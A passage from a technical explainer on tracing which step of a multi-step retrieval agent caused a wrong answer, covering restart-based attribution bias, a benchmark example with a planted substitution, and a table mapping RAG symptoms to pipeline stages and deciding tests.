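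The order of the tests probably explains much of the drop. The method restarted from step 1 first and stopped as soon as the answer became right. But restarting from step 1 also reruns step 2 without the planted fault, so the method attributes step 2's fault to step 1. Testing backwards from the last step should help, because the first step tested where a restart fixes the answer is then most likely the faulty one. Pothuru and colleagues leave this test for later work. *AgenTracer* (2025) also corrects steps from the beginning and selects the earliest correction that turns failure into success, so it may have the same bias.

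In one benchmark question, the agent must name the president of the country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with Satyo Husodo's country of birth. In the undamaged run, it found Indonesia, then East Timor, then Francisco Guterres. When the program replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the second set of results, the agent answered that the president's name was not provided. The coverage and restart methods picked step 1 as the failed step, and the judge picked step 3. Only the method that repaired one search and kept the others picked step 2, where the replacement was made.

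The pump manufacturer's safest preparation is to mark a gold passage for every step of a multi-step test question. The engineer can then read a failed run from the start to find the first query that is about the wrong thing or the first result that lacks its gold passage. To confirm the cause, the engineer inserts the right passage at that point, lets the agent continue, and repeats this several times. The engineer also restarts the agent from the same point the same number of times without the correction, to measure how often the answer changes by chance.

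### Symptoms and deciding tests

| Symptom | Likely stage | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| The right document comes back, but the passage lacks the pump's name or the date | Chunking | Check whether any single chunk contains all the evidence |
| Exact search also misses the gold passage | Embedding model, or k too small | Look up the passage's exact rank |
| Exact search finds the gold passage, but the system's search doesn't | Index | Raise search effort; for compressed vectors, also score more candidates again |
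| The gold passage is a candidate but not in the prompt | Reranker or token limit | Add it to the prompt and generate again |
| The prompt contains the evidence, but the answer is wrong or declined | Generator or distractors | Use only the gold passages, then change the generator |
| The answer is right, but no passage supports it | Retrieval, hidden by memory | Ask again without passages, then trace the gold passage |
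| An agent's passages fit its query, but the query names the wrong pump | An earlier search or the agent's reasoning | Correct the earlier result and continue from there |
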